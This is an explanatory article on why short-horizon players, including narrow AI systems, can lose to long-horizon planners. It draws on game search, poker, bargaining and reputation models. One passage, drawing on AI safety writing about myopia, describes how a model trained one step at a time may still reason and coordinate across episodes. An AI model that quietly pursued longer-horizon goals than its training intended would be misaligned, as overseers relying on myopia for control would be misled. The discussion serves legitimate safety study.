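# Why a narrow, short-horizon AI can lose to a rival that plans over the long game

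## What is a short-horizon AI, and what counts as losing to a planner?

A player's horizon is how far into the future its goal or calculation reaches, whether the player is a person, a firm or a computer program. A short-horizon player picks the move with the best near-term result. A planner picks moves for their long-term effects, and accepts a loss now when it expects a larger gain later. Game theorists, economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have studied contests between the two. The planner often wins, but in some contests its extra foresight gives it no advantage.

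In the board game Othello, for example, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs flip to that colour. Whoever has more discs at the end wins, so beginners tend to flip as many as they can on every turn. In *Othello*, the former world champion Brian Rose (2005) describes a game in which a novice playing White flips seven discs at once. Black, an expert, replies with a quiet move on the edge. White now has only one legal move, onto the square diagonally next to a corner, and the rules require White to make it. Black then takes the corner. Neither player can ever flip a corner disc or the discs that Black goes on to build out from it. In a more extreme position from le Comte's *Introduction to Othello*, White leads by 46 discs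 to 2 with sixteen moves left, but Black finishes with 46 if both sides play their best.

The novice's mistake can be explained by what the novice counted as well as by a failure to look ahead. In a second game that Rose describes, White flips nine discs, and Black's legal moves immediately increase from seven to seventeen. A player who looked just one move ahead would have noticed this by counting the opponent's available moves instead of discs, so White's trouble in that game came at least as much from what it counted as from how far it looked.

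### Five properties that share a label

"Short-horizon" can describe a system's goal. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) defines a greedy agent as one that maximises its profit at the present step, and a farsighted agent as one that maximises its total profit over the whole interaction, usually with somewhat less weight on later profits. A greedy agent may foresee the later consequences of its choice perfectly well, but it gives them no weight. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman also distinguish short-term from long-term AI largely by its goals.

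An AI with a long-term goal can still search only a few moves ahead. A chess program may aim only to win at the end, yet stop calculating after a certain number of moves, called its lookahead depth, because the possible continuations multiply too fast. Where the search stops, the program needs an evaluation function, which estimates how good the position is. The Othello program WZebra, which Rose set to look 20 moves ahead, valued one opening position at +1.73 for White, or a win by about two discs. The novice's evaluation function was the disc count. In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which the AI researcher Paul Christiano posted as paulfchristiano, a reader listed six senses in which an AI's preferences might be "short" or "long", including search depth. Christiano replied that search depth sounded to him like a measure of how good an AI is at optimising, and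 had no bearing on what it optimises.

How much a shallow search hurts performance depends on the evaluation function, and a good enough one can substitute for searching deeper. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026), which deals with the choice of experiments, defines a class of choosers that rank each action by what it will let them observe within a fixed number of steps, relative to cost. For any such number, an adversary can design a problem whose benefit requires a chain of preparations one step longer, so the chooser does not see it. A chooser whose score gives separate credit for capabilities that become useful later does not belong to this class.

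Training can also have a short horizon. When developers fine-tune a language model (a program that generates text) on human preferences, the model receives a prompt and produces one response, which earns one score. The episode then ends, so there are no later steps for the training to take into account. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, model this as a decision problem with a horizon of one step and no discounting. In agentic training, by contrast, a model takes many actions in a changing environment and learns from the rewards along the way.

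An AI trained one step at a time may still learn to think further ahead. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI safety, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, where "myopic" means having a horizon of a single step. It warns that myopic training may produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a grader who scores one answer at a time may be scoring a ten-year investment plan, and a model that reasons ten years ahead will probably write a better one. Proposals to train AI only on short tasks, with outside approval supplying the longer view, have to account for this possibility.

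The essay's example is a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it, but may refrain if it expects its predecessors to have reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, they pressed too, so it starts the episode 10 points down and ends at −9. If it refrains, so did they, and it ends at 0. Whether real systems would reason this way is speculative, but the example shows that a one-step goal does not always produce one-step behaviour.

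Some systems have a short horizon because they adapt only to past rewards. For example, a pricing program might repeat whichever price earned the most in recent weeks. It may keep years of records, but it has no model of how today's price will change what its competitors do next month. Even a no-regret learner, whose average result over time approaches that of its best fixed action in hindsight, can lack such a model.

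Narrowness is independent of all four. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Weak AI (Narrow AI)* defines a narrow AI as a system designed for specific tasks, such as playing chess. When comparing such a system with a planner, it also matters that its model of the world, available actions and goal all stay inside one bounded task. WZebra plays only Othello, but it looks 20 moves ahead. Language models, by contrast, are very broad but sometimes fail to follow through. In *SidConArena* (2026), a bargaining game in which language-model agents trade and build up production, a typical failure was that an agent made defensible choices each turn but did not acquire productive assets early, which left it weak at the end.

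A language model's horizon may not be a stable trait. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports experiments in which some agents were told to be myopic and others to maximise their total over all rounds. Agents given neither instruction behaved as if they switched at random between the two, and the pattern varied a good deal between models. An operator can lengthen or shorten a model's horizon, at least in its stated objective, by adding a sentence to the prompt.

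### The arithmetic of discounting

The usual way to write a preference for sooner over later is the discount factor g, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. If R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it and so on, the player maximises the discounted sum

G = R₁ + gR₂ + g²R₃ + g³R₄ + …

When g is 0, only the next reward counts. As g approaches 1, the agent values future rewards more strongly, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

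A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1−g). The whole infinite future therefore counts as much as 1/(1−g) steps at full value, and that number is the common rule of thumb for the horizon. A discount factor of 0.5 gives a horizon of 2 steps. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of 0.99, which comes to about 100 steps.

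Rewards beyond this horizon still count. With g at 0.99, those more than 100 steps away carry about 37% of the total weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead uses the point beyond which only half the weight remains, which is about 69 steps for the same g. Either measure works for comparing players, as long as the same one is used for all of them.

Even a patient player can have good reason to act as if g were low, because the game may end soon. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) restates an old result that an endless problem with discounting is equivalent to one without discounting that has a 1−g chance of stopping at each step. Such a problem lasts 1/(1−g) steps on average, which matches the rule of thumb.

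Suppose a player can take 3 points at once or 10 points five steps later. The later prize is worth 10g⁵ today, so waiting is better only if g is above about 0.79. A player with g at 0.7 values the later prize at 1.7 points and takes the 3, while a player with g at 0.9 values it at 5.9 and waits. If the later prize were 4 points instead of 10, the threshold would rise to about 0.94. Even a player with g at 0.99 will take the 3 points if its search stops after four steps, before reaching the later prize, unless its evaluation function scores the positions leading there highly enough.

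A more patient player does not always choose the delayed reward. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where one branch pays 10 immediately and the other pays nothing, then 50, then −50. With a discount factor of g, the second branch is worth 50g − 50g², which is more than 10 only when g is between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. A very short-sighted player takes the 10 because it barely values the later 50. A very far-sighted player also takes the 10, because the loss that follows cancels out the 50. Only a player in between chooses the second branch and incurs the loss, because it gives enough weight to the 50 but too little to the loss after it.

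### Equilibrium and commitment

A rival reacts to what the AI does, so describing their contest requires some terms from game theory. In a zero-sum game, such as Othello or chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, both sides can gain or lose together, as they do in most trade. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only its own.

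Suppose a supplier chooses the quality of its goods while a buyer chooses the size of its order. Each cell lists the supplier's payoff first.

| | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| High quality | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Low quality earns the supplier one more point whatever the buyer does, so a supplier that cares only about this round will choose it. A buyer who expects low quality orders little. This outcome, which gives the supplier 2 points and the buyer 1, is the only Nash equilibrium.

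If the supplier could bind itself to high quality before the buyer ordered, the buyer would place a large order and both would gain, with the supplier getting 3 and the buyer 2. The supplier can do even better by committing to deliver high quality at random, slightly more than a third of the time. A large order is still the buyer's best reply, and the supplier averages close to 3.67. This is its Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing to a strategy first when the other player then chooses its best reply. The buyer averages about 0.67, which is less than it had in the equilibrium. Commitment by the stronger planner can therefore leave the other side better or worse off, even in the same game.

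The horizon matters because the supplier's promise is hard to believe in a single round, when breaking it earns an extra point. A supplier that values future orders can give up that point today to protect those orders.

In two-player zero-sum games, the Stackelberg value equals the equilibrium value, so a planner can gain only if its rival makes a mistake. Exploiting an opponent means doing better against it than a flawless opponent would allow. Rose thought in 2005 that a perfectly played game of Othello would end in a draw. If so, everything Black won from the novice was exploitation.

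### Three meanings of losing

Saying that a short-horizon AI "loses" to a planner may mean that it ends up with less than its rival. In Othello only this comparison matters, so finishing with 30 discs to the rival's 34 is a defeat. In trade this standard can mislead. The buyer who gets 2 while the supplier gets 3 has less than the supplier, but twice what it would get in equilibrium. The buyer should mind the gap only if relative position matters for something later, such as a bidding war.

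Losing can also mean that a short-horizon AI does worse than it could have done, whoever comes out ahead. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) reports an example from simulated agents in a repeated game of cooperation. When one agent planned two steps ahead instead of one, its rate of cooperation rose from 0.470 to 0.947 and its own average payoff rose from 2.373 to 2.928. The agent earned about a fifth less when it planned only one step ahead, even though no rival had to beat it. These figures come from one setting of a small simulation, so they are more useful as an illustration than as an estimate of the effect's size.

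Elimination is the most serious kind of loss, because it ends the contest and makes any earlier lead worthless. According to ChessKid's *Legal's Mate*, Saint Brie believed around 1750 that he had won the French master Legal's queen, and Legal checkmated him two moves later with a trap that chess players still learn, though historians dispute the details. Planners can be eliminated too. An Othello expert who deliberately keeps few discs risks losing all of them, which tournaments usually score as 64–0 however empty the board is. Black's two discs in le Comte's position were enough to win, but Black had to avoid losing every disc before reaching it.

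Whether a short-horizon AI can lose in any of these ways depends on the contest as much as on the players. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a study of language-model agents, defines a "myopic trap" as a first move that ranks near the top on a step-by-step score but leads to substantially worse prospects than some alternative. The study identifies these traps from a map of the problem alone, before any agent has played. If a contest has no such traps and a rival cannot create them, taking the best-looking step does little or no harm. Even in a contest with traps, the planner has to recognise the better path, survive the early losses and keep what it gains at the end.

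## How does an opponent exploit a player that looks only a few moves ahead?

Board-game programs provide the clearest examples of the traps a planner can set, because programmers know exactly how many moves ahead these programs look. Such a program misjudges any position whose consequences come after the last move it examines. An opponent who knows roughly how far ahead it looks can steer the game towards those positions.

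### How a depth-limited search chooses a move

Many of these programs use minimax, a method for two-player zero-sum games that *Minibal* (2026) describes in its standard form. The program builds a tree of possible continuations to a fixed depth, scores the positions at the bottom with its evaluation function, and carries those scores back up. A position where the program moves gets the highest score among the positions just below it, while a position where the opponent moves gets the lowest, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply. The program then plays the move with the highest score.

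Programmers measure search depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one side. A depth-2 search covers the program's move and the opponent's reply. If every position offers ten moves, a depth-2 search ends in 100 positions, a depth-4 search in 10,000 and a depth-10 search in ten billion. Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot change the decision, which allows a deeper search with the same amount of computation. According to *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025), the program behaves as if the game ended where the search stops.

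### A bait just beyond the search depth

Suppose a planner leaves a pawn where the program's queen can take it. If the queen takes the pawn, the planner can make a quiet move that cuts off the queen's retreat, then capture the queen on the fourth ply whatever the program does in between. Under a common scoring system that counts a pawn as 1 point and a queen as 9, the program gains 1 point for the pawn and then loses 9 for the queen.

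| Program's move | Planner's reply | Score after 2 plies | Score after 4 plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the pawn | Any move | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the pawn | An unrelated move | +1 | +1 |
| Takes the pawn | Cuts off the queen | +1 | −8 |

A depth-2 search scores taking the pawn at +1 and leaving it at 0, so the program takes the pawn, then loses its queen and ends at −8. A depth-3 search leads to the same mistake because the opponent doesn't capture the queen until the fourth ply. A depth-4 search includes that capture, so the program leaves the pawn alone.

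A better evaluation function would also solve the problem. If the function checked whether the queen had a safe square left, it could score the position after the quiet move at −8, and the depth-2 program would leave the pawn alone. The score wouldn't have to be exact, since anything below 0 would lead to the same choice. With ten moves per position, searching two plies deeper multiplies the number of final positions by a hundred, while the check adds only a little work at each one. In a game like chess, where both sides can see the whole board, a perfect evaluation function would make even a one-ply search sufficient.

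A flawless opponent would not fall for a trap, so a planner has to consider its opponent's limits before giving anything up to set one. *CogniPlay* (2025) describes an early attempt at this by Jansen, who modified minimax to use statistical knowledge of how the opponent searches.

Suppose the planner loses half a point by setting the trap if the program leaves the pawn. The depth-2 program still prefers the visible +1 from taking the pawn to the +0.5 from declining it. If p is the probability that the program takes the pawn, the planner expects to gain 8p − 0.5(1 − p) points. This is positive whenever p is above 1/17, or about 6%, so the trap is worth trying even if the planner is quite unsure of the program's depth. If the planner would instead lose 4 points when the program declines, p would need to be above one third.

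### The horizon effect

A program can also lose heavily when its opponent hasn't set a trap, because it keeps giving up material to delay an unavoidable loss until it lies beyond the moves the program searches. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named this the horizon effect. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), he traced it to the interaction between the evaluation function and the rules for stopping the search.

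The doctoral thesis *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) gives an example in which Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop. The program plays White and searches three plies. It then runs a simple quiescence search, which examines captures until no more would change the score, so that it doesn't stop in the middle of an exchange. If White retreats the bishop immediately, Black advances a pawn and shuts it in on the second ply. White makes some other move on the third, and the quiescence search correctly finds that the bishop is lost.

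White can instead start by advancing a pawn in the centre, and Black's best reply is to capture it. White then retreats the bishop on the third ply, where the regular search stops. Black would next shut the bishop in with a pawn advance, but the quiescence search skips that move because it isn't a capture. The program therefore scores the bishop as safe and gives up a pawn to reach this position.

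On its next turn, the program still faces the threat and looks for something else to give up. Berliner expected it to trade a rook for a less valuable bishop to delay the loss again. He had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind. Black only has to answer each delay sensibly and keep the threat in place. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, which retells the example, points out that any human player would see immediately that the bishop was lost.

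Berliner also described the opposite mistake, where a program takes a gain too early because it can't account for a larger one later. In his example, White has a pawn that is close to becoming a queen, and a program searching three plies advances it immediately. Black gives up a knight to stop it, which leaves White ahead but needing to force a difficult checkmate with a bishop and a knight. White could have first made two bishop moves that Black couldn't prevent, which would have forced the pawn through without allowing Black to exchange the knight for it. Berliner's advice was to compare the different ways of using the pawn's advantage before acting on it.

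Human players learned to exploit these programs' weaknesses, often by playing cautiously and building slow advantages, such as a pawn that would matter only in the endgame. By the time the danger came within the program's search, it was often too late to respond.

### Searching further where it matters

Programmers responded by extending the search only in selected places. The chess programmer Richard Greenblatt had his program search two more plies whenever it found a new best line, to check that the reason for preferring it still held. This extension is enough to expose the false rescue of the bishop. However, Berliner observed that it could detect only whether a one-move threat had gone away and would miss threats that needed two or more moves. He concluded that moving the horizon further out would not solve the problem. As late as 1992, the computer scientist Tony Marsland, quoted on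 the Chessprogramming wiki, called the effect an unresolved defect of chess programs.

Berliner's program, CAPS-II, followed far fewer moves from each position and regularly searched to 10 plies, when the best programs of the time reached about 5. It solved some problems that needed long sequences of moves, but missed others that a shallow search of every move would have solved. It also played full games poorly, partly because it lacked the knowledge to evaluate positions. An opponent can therefore exploit the moves that a selective search leaves out.

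Some newer search methods have no fixed depth. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (2026) describes unbounded minimax, which repeatedly adds one move to the line of play that currently looks best. This should work well against the pawn bait, because taking the pawn looks best at first and the program, given enough time, will keep extending that line until it finds the loss of the queen. The method is less suited to finding a sacrifice whose benefit comes much later, because the program may take a long time to return to a line that starts badly.

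### Planning against a known search limit

In poker, auctions and negotiations, unlike in chess, each side has private information. Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, model how a planner should play against a short-horizon opponent in such settings. The planner understands the whole game and commits to a strategy first. The opponent then responds to that strategy, but looks only k moves ahead and uses an evaluation function, h, to estimate the value of what lies beyond.

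The opponent scores each available action a as

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | I) × Σₜ P(t | s, a) × h(t)

Here I is everything the opponent knows when it has to move. Each s is a situation consistent with that knowledge, such as one hand of cards the planner might hold, and each t is a position k moves later. The opponent calculates the probabilities from the planner's actual strategy and assumes it will play its own best moves in between. It then picks an action with the highest V. It may abandon that plan a few moves later because it can then see further into the game.

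The planner chooses the strategy that earns it the most real payoff, given the opponent's responses. In a zero-sum game, committing first gains nothing against an opponent that maximises its real payoff. But this opponent maximises h, so the planner may be able to earn more by making actions that are bad for the opponent score well on h.

Kuhn poker, a card game played with only a jack, a queen and a king, shows how this can happen. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and the higher card wins unless someone folds. Player 1 can check or bet one more chip. If Player 1 checks, Player 2 can check or bet, and if Player 2 bets, Player 1 must call or fold.

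Suppose the planner is Player 1 and has checked, and Player 2 holds the jack. If Player 2 also checks, it is certain to lose one chip. If it bets as a bluff, it wins one chip when the planner folds and loses two when the planner calls. In one equilibrium of the game, Player 1 folds a queen two times out of three at this point and never folds a king. The bluff then averages 0 chips against a queen and −2 against a king, or −1 overall, which is the same as checking.

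A depth-1 opponent with exact equilibrium values uses these averages even if the planner has committed to a different strategy. The planner can exploit this by calling with every queen and betting with an occasional king, so that it is slightly more likely to hold a queen when it checks. This raises the opponent's estimate of the bluff's value to just above −1. The opponent now bluffs with every jack after a check, and loses two chips each time instead of the one it would lose by checking. Over all six possible deals, the planner earns close to 1/6 of a chip per hand, whereas Player 1 would lose 1/18 if both sides played perfectly. A depth-2 opponent would consider the planner's call after its bet, and would check instead.

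Kroer and Sandholm ran experiments on Kuhn poker, whose game tree has 55 nodes, and on KJ, a larger game with two kings, two jacks, two rounds of betting and 199 nodes. They averaged at least 1,000 runs for each setting. When several of the opponent's actions tied for the highest score, they assumed the opponent chose the one worst for the planner, so their estimates of the planner's gains are conservative.

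In Kuhn poker, the planner, playing as Player 1, could exploit a depth-1 opponent even when that opponent had exact equilibrium values. A depth-2 opponent obtained the value of the game, which is the average result when both sides play flawlessly. But Player 2 in Kuhn poker is never more than two moves from the end of the hand, so this result gives little indication of how much depth would be enough in a longer game. Kroer and Sandholm also prove that exact equilibrium values do not always protect a player with limited lookahead.

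They then added random errors to the evaluation function. In Kuhn poker, exploitability rose steadily as the errors grew, at both depths and in both seats. In KJ, a depth-1 opponent did significantly worse than a depth-2 opponent when the errors were small, but both did about equally badly when the errors were large. The errors affected every position, including the final ones, so searching deeper did not give more reliable evaluations.

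In a second version of the experiment, the final positions had no error, and errors built up with distance from the end. This version produced the largest difference between the two depths, in KJ with the planner as Player 2. Extra lookahead therefore seems to protect a player most when it reaches positions the player can judge more accurately.

### The cost of misjudging the opponent

Kroer and Sandholm's planner needs the opponent's evaluation function, and can lose if it has the wrong one. In the Kuhn poker example, suppose the opponent never bluffs and bets only with a king. The planner still calls with every queen, so it loses an extra chip whenever it has a queen and the opponent has the king. The plan that earned about 1/6 of a chip per hand now loses about 1/6, three times what flawless play would lose.

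This matters less when the opponent is unlikely to notice the planner's mistake. Kroer and Sandholm mention passengers who dodge train fares and evolving populations that doctors might try to steer with a sequence of treatments. A rival AI company would have much more reason to disguise how its system makes decisions.

The planner can also protect itself by giving up some potential gain. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017), which the two researchers wrote with Gabriele Farina, describes a planner that allows for a range of possible evaluation functions instead of trusting a single estimate.

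*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) considers a planner whose search is also limited. Playing the best response to a model of the opponent can lead to significant losses if the model is wrong. The paper proposes a more cautious method, in which the planner assumes that the opponent follows the model only some of the time and otherwise plays as well as it can against the planner.

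*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) extends this line of work to mistakes the opponent will make beyond the depth of the planner's own search. In one of its examples, the planner answers a strong opening with an inferior move because its model of the opponent predicts a later mistake. A planner can therefore exploit a weakness beyond its own search depth if it has a good enough model of how the opponent behaves there.

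Even when a planner knows everything about its opponent, finding the best strategy can be extremely hard. Kroer and Sandholm show that the problem is manageable if the opponent looks one move ahead, knows the current position, and breaks ties either by a fixed rule or against the planner. If the opponent looks two moves ahead or has incomplete information, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their program solved most versions of KJ in under two seconds but could not solve the 1,935-node game of Leduc poker within two hours.

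This difficulty protects the short-horizon player only partly, because it applies to finding the best possible strategy, and a planner may need only a fairly good one. The Kuhn poker plan described above takes a few lines of arithmetic and turns a losing seat into a winning one.

### Reasoning about how far others can see

Economists have their own models of limited foresight. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) describes models by Ariel Rubinstein, Philippe Jehiel and Shaowei Ke in which players reason perfectly over a short horizon and use some other criterion to estimate payoffs beyond it. *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole economies. In its main model, everyone looks the same number of periods ahead, although the paper notes that this number could differ between agents.

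To exploit a difference in foresight, a player needs some idea of what the others can foresee. In *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight*, Turrini (2018) models players who have beliefs about how far ahead their opponents look, how those opponents evaluate positions, and what they believe about others. In his example, Ann can end the game with outcome g or pass the move to Bob. Bob can end it with f or pass to Charles, who chooses between d and e. Ann likes d best, then g, then e and f equally. Bob likes e best, then f, then d.

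Ann believes that Charles will choose d, but that Bob has overlooked d and expects Charles to choose e. So she passes to Bob, who passes to Charles hoping for e, and Charles chooses d, which gives Ann her favourite outcome. If Bob had noticed d, he would have chosen f, and Ann would have done better to end the game with g. Her plan therefore carries the same kind of risk as the planner's in Kuhn poker.

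Turrini also assumes that players can attribute to others only what they can see themselves. A player who looks six moves ahead can therefore work out what an opponent looking two moves ahead will miss. The short-horizon player may suspect that the opponent has a longer plan, but cannot work out what it is.

Finding a solution in Turrini's model is much easier than in Kroer and Sandholm's. The time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree, partly because every player knows the current position. But the tree grows exponentially with the length of the game, so analysing a full game of chess is still impractical.

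A planner may also benefit from looking further ahead when its rival judges the current state of the game correctly. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018) analyse a market where two firms take turns choosing how much of the same product to make, in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*. In the simplest version, production costs nothing and the price is 1 minus the firms' total output. If both firms consider only the immediate effect of their choices, each settles on an output of 1/3 and earns 1/9.

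Now suppose one firm, the planner, anticipates that if it produces more, its rival will respond by producing less. The planner raises its output to 1/2, and the short-horizon firm cuts its own to 1/4. The planner now earns 1/8, which is 12.5% more than before, while its rival earns 1/16, or about 44% less. The short-horizon firm has made the best immediate response to the planner's output, but the planner chose that output knowing what the response would be.

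This advantage depends on the rival looking less far ahead. In Mirrokni and colleagues' model, a firm that looks two moves ahead assumes that its rival looks only one. If both firms look two moves ahead and count their profits along the way, each expects the other to cut output and produces 3/8. The price falls, and both earn about 16% less than if neither had looked ahead.

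## What does patience win in bargaining, threats and repeated dealings?

A player that foresees everything that will happen can still lose to a more patient rival if it gives less weight to later rewards. Economists have worked out what patience, measured by the discount factor, is worth in bargaining, in threats against competitors, and in long relationships where both sides could gain.

### Dividing a prize

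Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two players who have to agree on how to divide a pie. One proposes a division, and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection they swap roles and try again, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a player's eventual share by that player's discount factor, d1 for Player 1 and d2 for Player 2, which reduces it.

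A responder accepts an offer if it is worth at least as much as waiting to make its own proposal in the next round. The proposer therefore offers exactly that much and keeps the rest. Vidal, in *Rubenstein Bargaining Solution*, uses this to find P, the share that Player 1 gets whenever it proposes. The argument works backwards through three rounds:

- In the third round, Player 1 proposes and gets P.
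- In the second round, Player 2 proposes. Player 1 could reject the offer and get P a round later, which is worth d1P now. Player 2 therefore offers d1P and keeps 1 − d1P.
- In the first round, Player 1 proposes. Player 2 could reject the offer and get 1 − d1P a round later, so Player 1 offers d2(1 − d1P) and keeps the rest.

The game has no final round, so Player 1 is in the same position in the first round as in the third and must get the same share. This means that

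P = 1 − d2(1 − d1P), which gives P = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1d2)

Player 2 gets the remainder. The derivation rules out empty threats. If Player 2 announces that it will reject anything below 60% but would gain by accepting less, Player 1 has no reason to believe it. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) presents the model as a good example of how much the requirement that threats be credible, which game theorists call subgame perfection, can achieve.

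The table shows what a patient player with a discount factor of 0.9 gets against three different rivals.

| Rival's discount factor | Patient player's share if it proposes first | Patient player's share if the rival proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 82% |
| 0 | 100% | 90% |

Against a rival with a discount factor of 0.5, the patient player gets most of the pie whoever starts. If the rounds became very short while each player's impatience per hour stayed the same, the patient player's share would approach about 87%, whoever starts. The patient player gets more because both players know it could wait, even though they agree in the first round.

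Looking further ahead would not help the impatient player here. A purchasing program might analyse every possible counter-offer correctly and still accept 9% because its operator set it to value only a deal made today.

The size of the advantage depends on how delay hurts the players. Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount in each round of delay. If the first proposer loses even slightly less per round than the other player, it gets the whole pie in the only equilibrium. The outcome also depends on what happens while the players disagree. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the two sides play a separate game during each round without an agreement, much as a union can strike or keep working during wage talks. Bargaining can then have many equilibria, and the discount factors alone no longer determine who gets what.

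Rubinstein's formula also assumes that each player knows how patient the other is and cares only about its own share. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* used unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness affected the outcome, as well as rational calculation. The model that fitted the data included a bias towards refusing unequal offers. An impatient person might therefore turn down an offer of 9% out of resentment, and a planner that expected this would have to offer more.

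### Threats against competitors

Patience can also make a threat worth carrying out. In an example from the game theorist Reinhard Selten, a chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, one potential competitor decides whether to open a shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the competitor earns 1 elsewhere. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which gives each 0.

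The chain loses 2 points in a town by fighting a price war there, but doing so may deter later competitors. Suppose for now that the towns never run out, and that three price wars are enough to keep everyone else out. With a discount factor of g, the total value of fighting is 5g³/(1−g), compared with 2/(1−g) for sharing every market.

| Discount factor | Three price wars, then no competitors | Sharing every market |
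|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36.45 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 4 |

More generally, n price wars are worth fighting if gⁿ is above 0.4, so g has to be above 0.4 for one price war, about 0.74 for three and about 0.91 for ten. A chain with a discount factor of 0.5 would fight once to secure all the remaining towns, but not twice.

These sums depend on price wars frightening off competitors, which Selten (1974) gave a reason to doubt in *The Chain Store Paradox*. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it will share the market and the last competitor will enter. A price war in the second-to-last town can't change this, so the chain will share there too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so every competitor enters. Selten described the conflict between this conclusion and plausible behaviour as disturbing.

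Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, answered the paradox. Selten's argument requires competitors to be certain that the chain prefers sharing, so they expect it to share with the next entrant even after it has fought every previous one. Both papers allow a small chance that the chain is a committed fighter, which always starts a price war. The chain's past behaviour is then evidence of what it will do next.

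With Selten's payoffs, a competitor enters only if it thinks the chance of a price war is at most one half. Let p be its probability that the chain is a committed fighter, and q its overall probability of a price war. If it enters and the chain fights, later competitors should raise p to p/q by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Since q is at most one half, each price war at least doubles p. If p started at one in a thousand, it would pass one half after at most nine price wars, and nobody would enter after that.

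The chain may not have to fight at all. Kreps and Wilson show that with the same chance of one in a thousand and no discounting, competitors stay out as long as more than ten towns remain, because they expect even a chain that dislikes price wars to fight to protect its reputation. In Selten's version with 20 towns, the first ten competitors would therefore stay out. Milgrom and Roberts likewise found that as competitors' doubts shrink towards zero, so does the probability of a price war, while the threat still deters entry.

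Even weaker doubt can be enough. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that competitors might stay out even if every one of them knows the chain prefers sharing. This can happen if each is unsure whether the others know, since the chain might then fight to impress the others.

A short-horizon chain that dislikes price wars can't use this strategy. Kreps and Wilson calculate a discount factor below which such a chain gives in to the first entrant, which is 0.4 with Selten's payoffs. The committed fighter in their model needs no patience, because it gains from a price war immediately. Its threat to fight is therefore credible even if it is short-sighted, and the patient chain profits by imitating this fighter.

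Economists disagree about how often firms do this. Critics argued that price wars cost too much and that a firm has cheaper ways to gain a monopoly. Milgrom and Roberts replied that a price war doesn't have to drive the rival out or recover its cost in the same market, as long as it discourages others. As a possible example, they cite the "fighting ships" that shipping lines used to undercut new entrants, which government studies documented in the early twentieth century. But they admit it's hard to tell whether the lines were trying to deter future competitors or only to beat the current one.

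### A guarantee for the patient player

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) extended the idea well beyond price wars. In its model, one long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once and care only about that round. Manea notes in *Reputation* that one very impatient player can replace the series. The result therefore also applies to a planner that repeatedly meets the same short-horizon AI, provided the AI responds to what it expects the planner to do in the current round.

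Suppose the opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the planner will always play its Stackelberg strategy, the single fixed action it would most like to commit to. Levine and Fudenberg prove that the planner then earns more than a certain minimum in every Nash equilibrium. As the planner's discount factor approaches 1, this minimum approaches what it would earn if it could commit.

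The proof uses the same kind of counting as the argument about price wars. If the planner plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, its opponents can fail to give the best reply only a limited number of times before they come to expect that strategy. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit (2024)* emphasises that the planner must be patient enough for those early rounds to become unimportant.

We can calculate how patient the chain store has to be. If competitors start out believing there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is a committed fighter, it can guarantee itself 5 points in all but at most nine towns. In the worst case those nine come first, and its average payoff, with later towns discounted, is 5g⁹. That is about 4.6 points when g is 0.99 and about 3.2 when g is 0.95. When g is 0.9 it is about 1.9, less than the 2 points the chain would get by sharing everywhere, though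 the chain might still do better than this minimum.

A planner's good reputation can hurt or help its opponent. A competitor that stays out earns 1 instead of the 2 it would get from sharing the market. But in the earlier supplier and buyer example, a reputation for high quality would leave both better off, so a buyer that thinks only about the current order gains from the supplier's patience.

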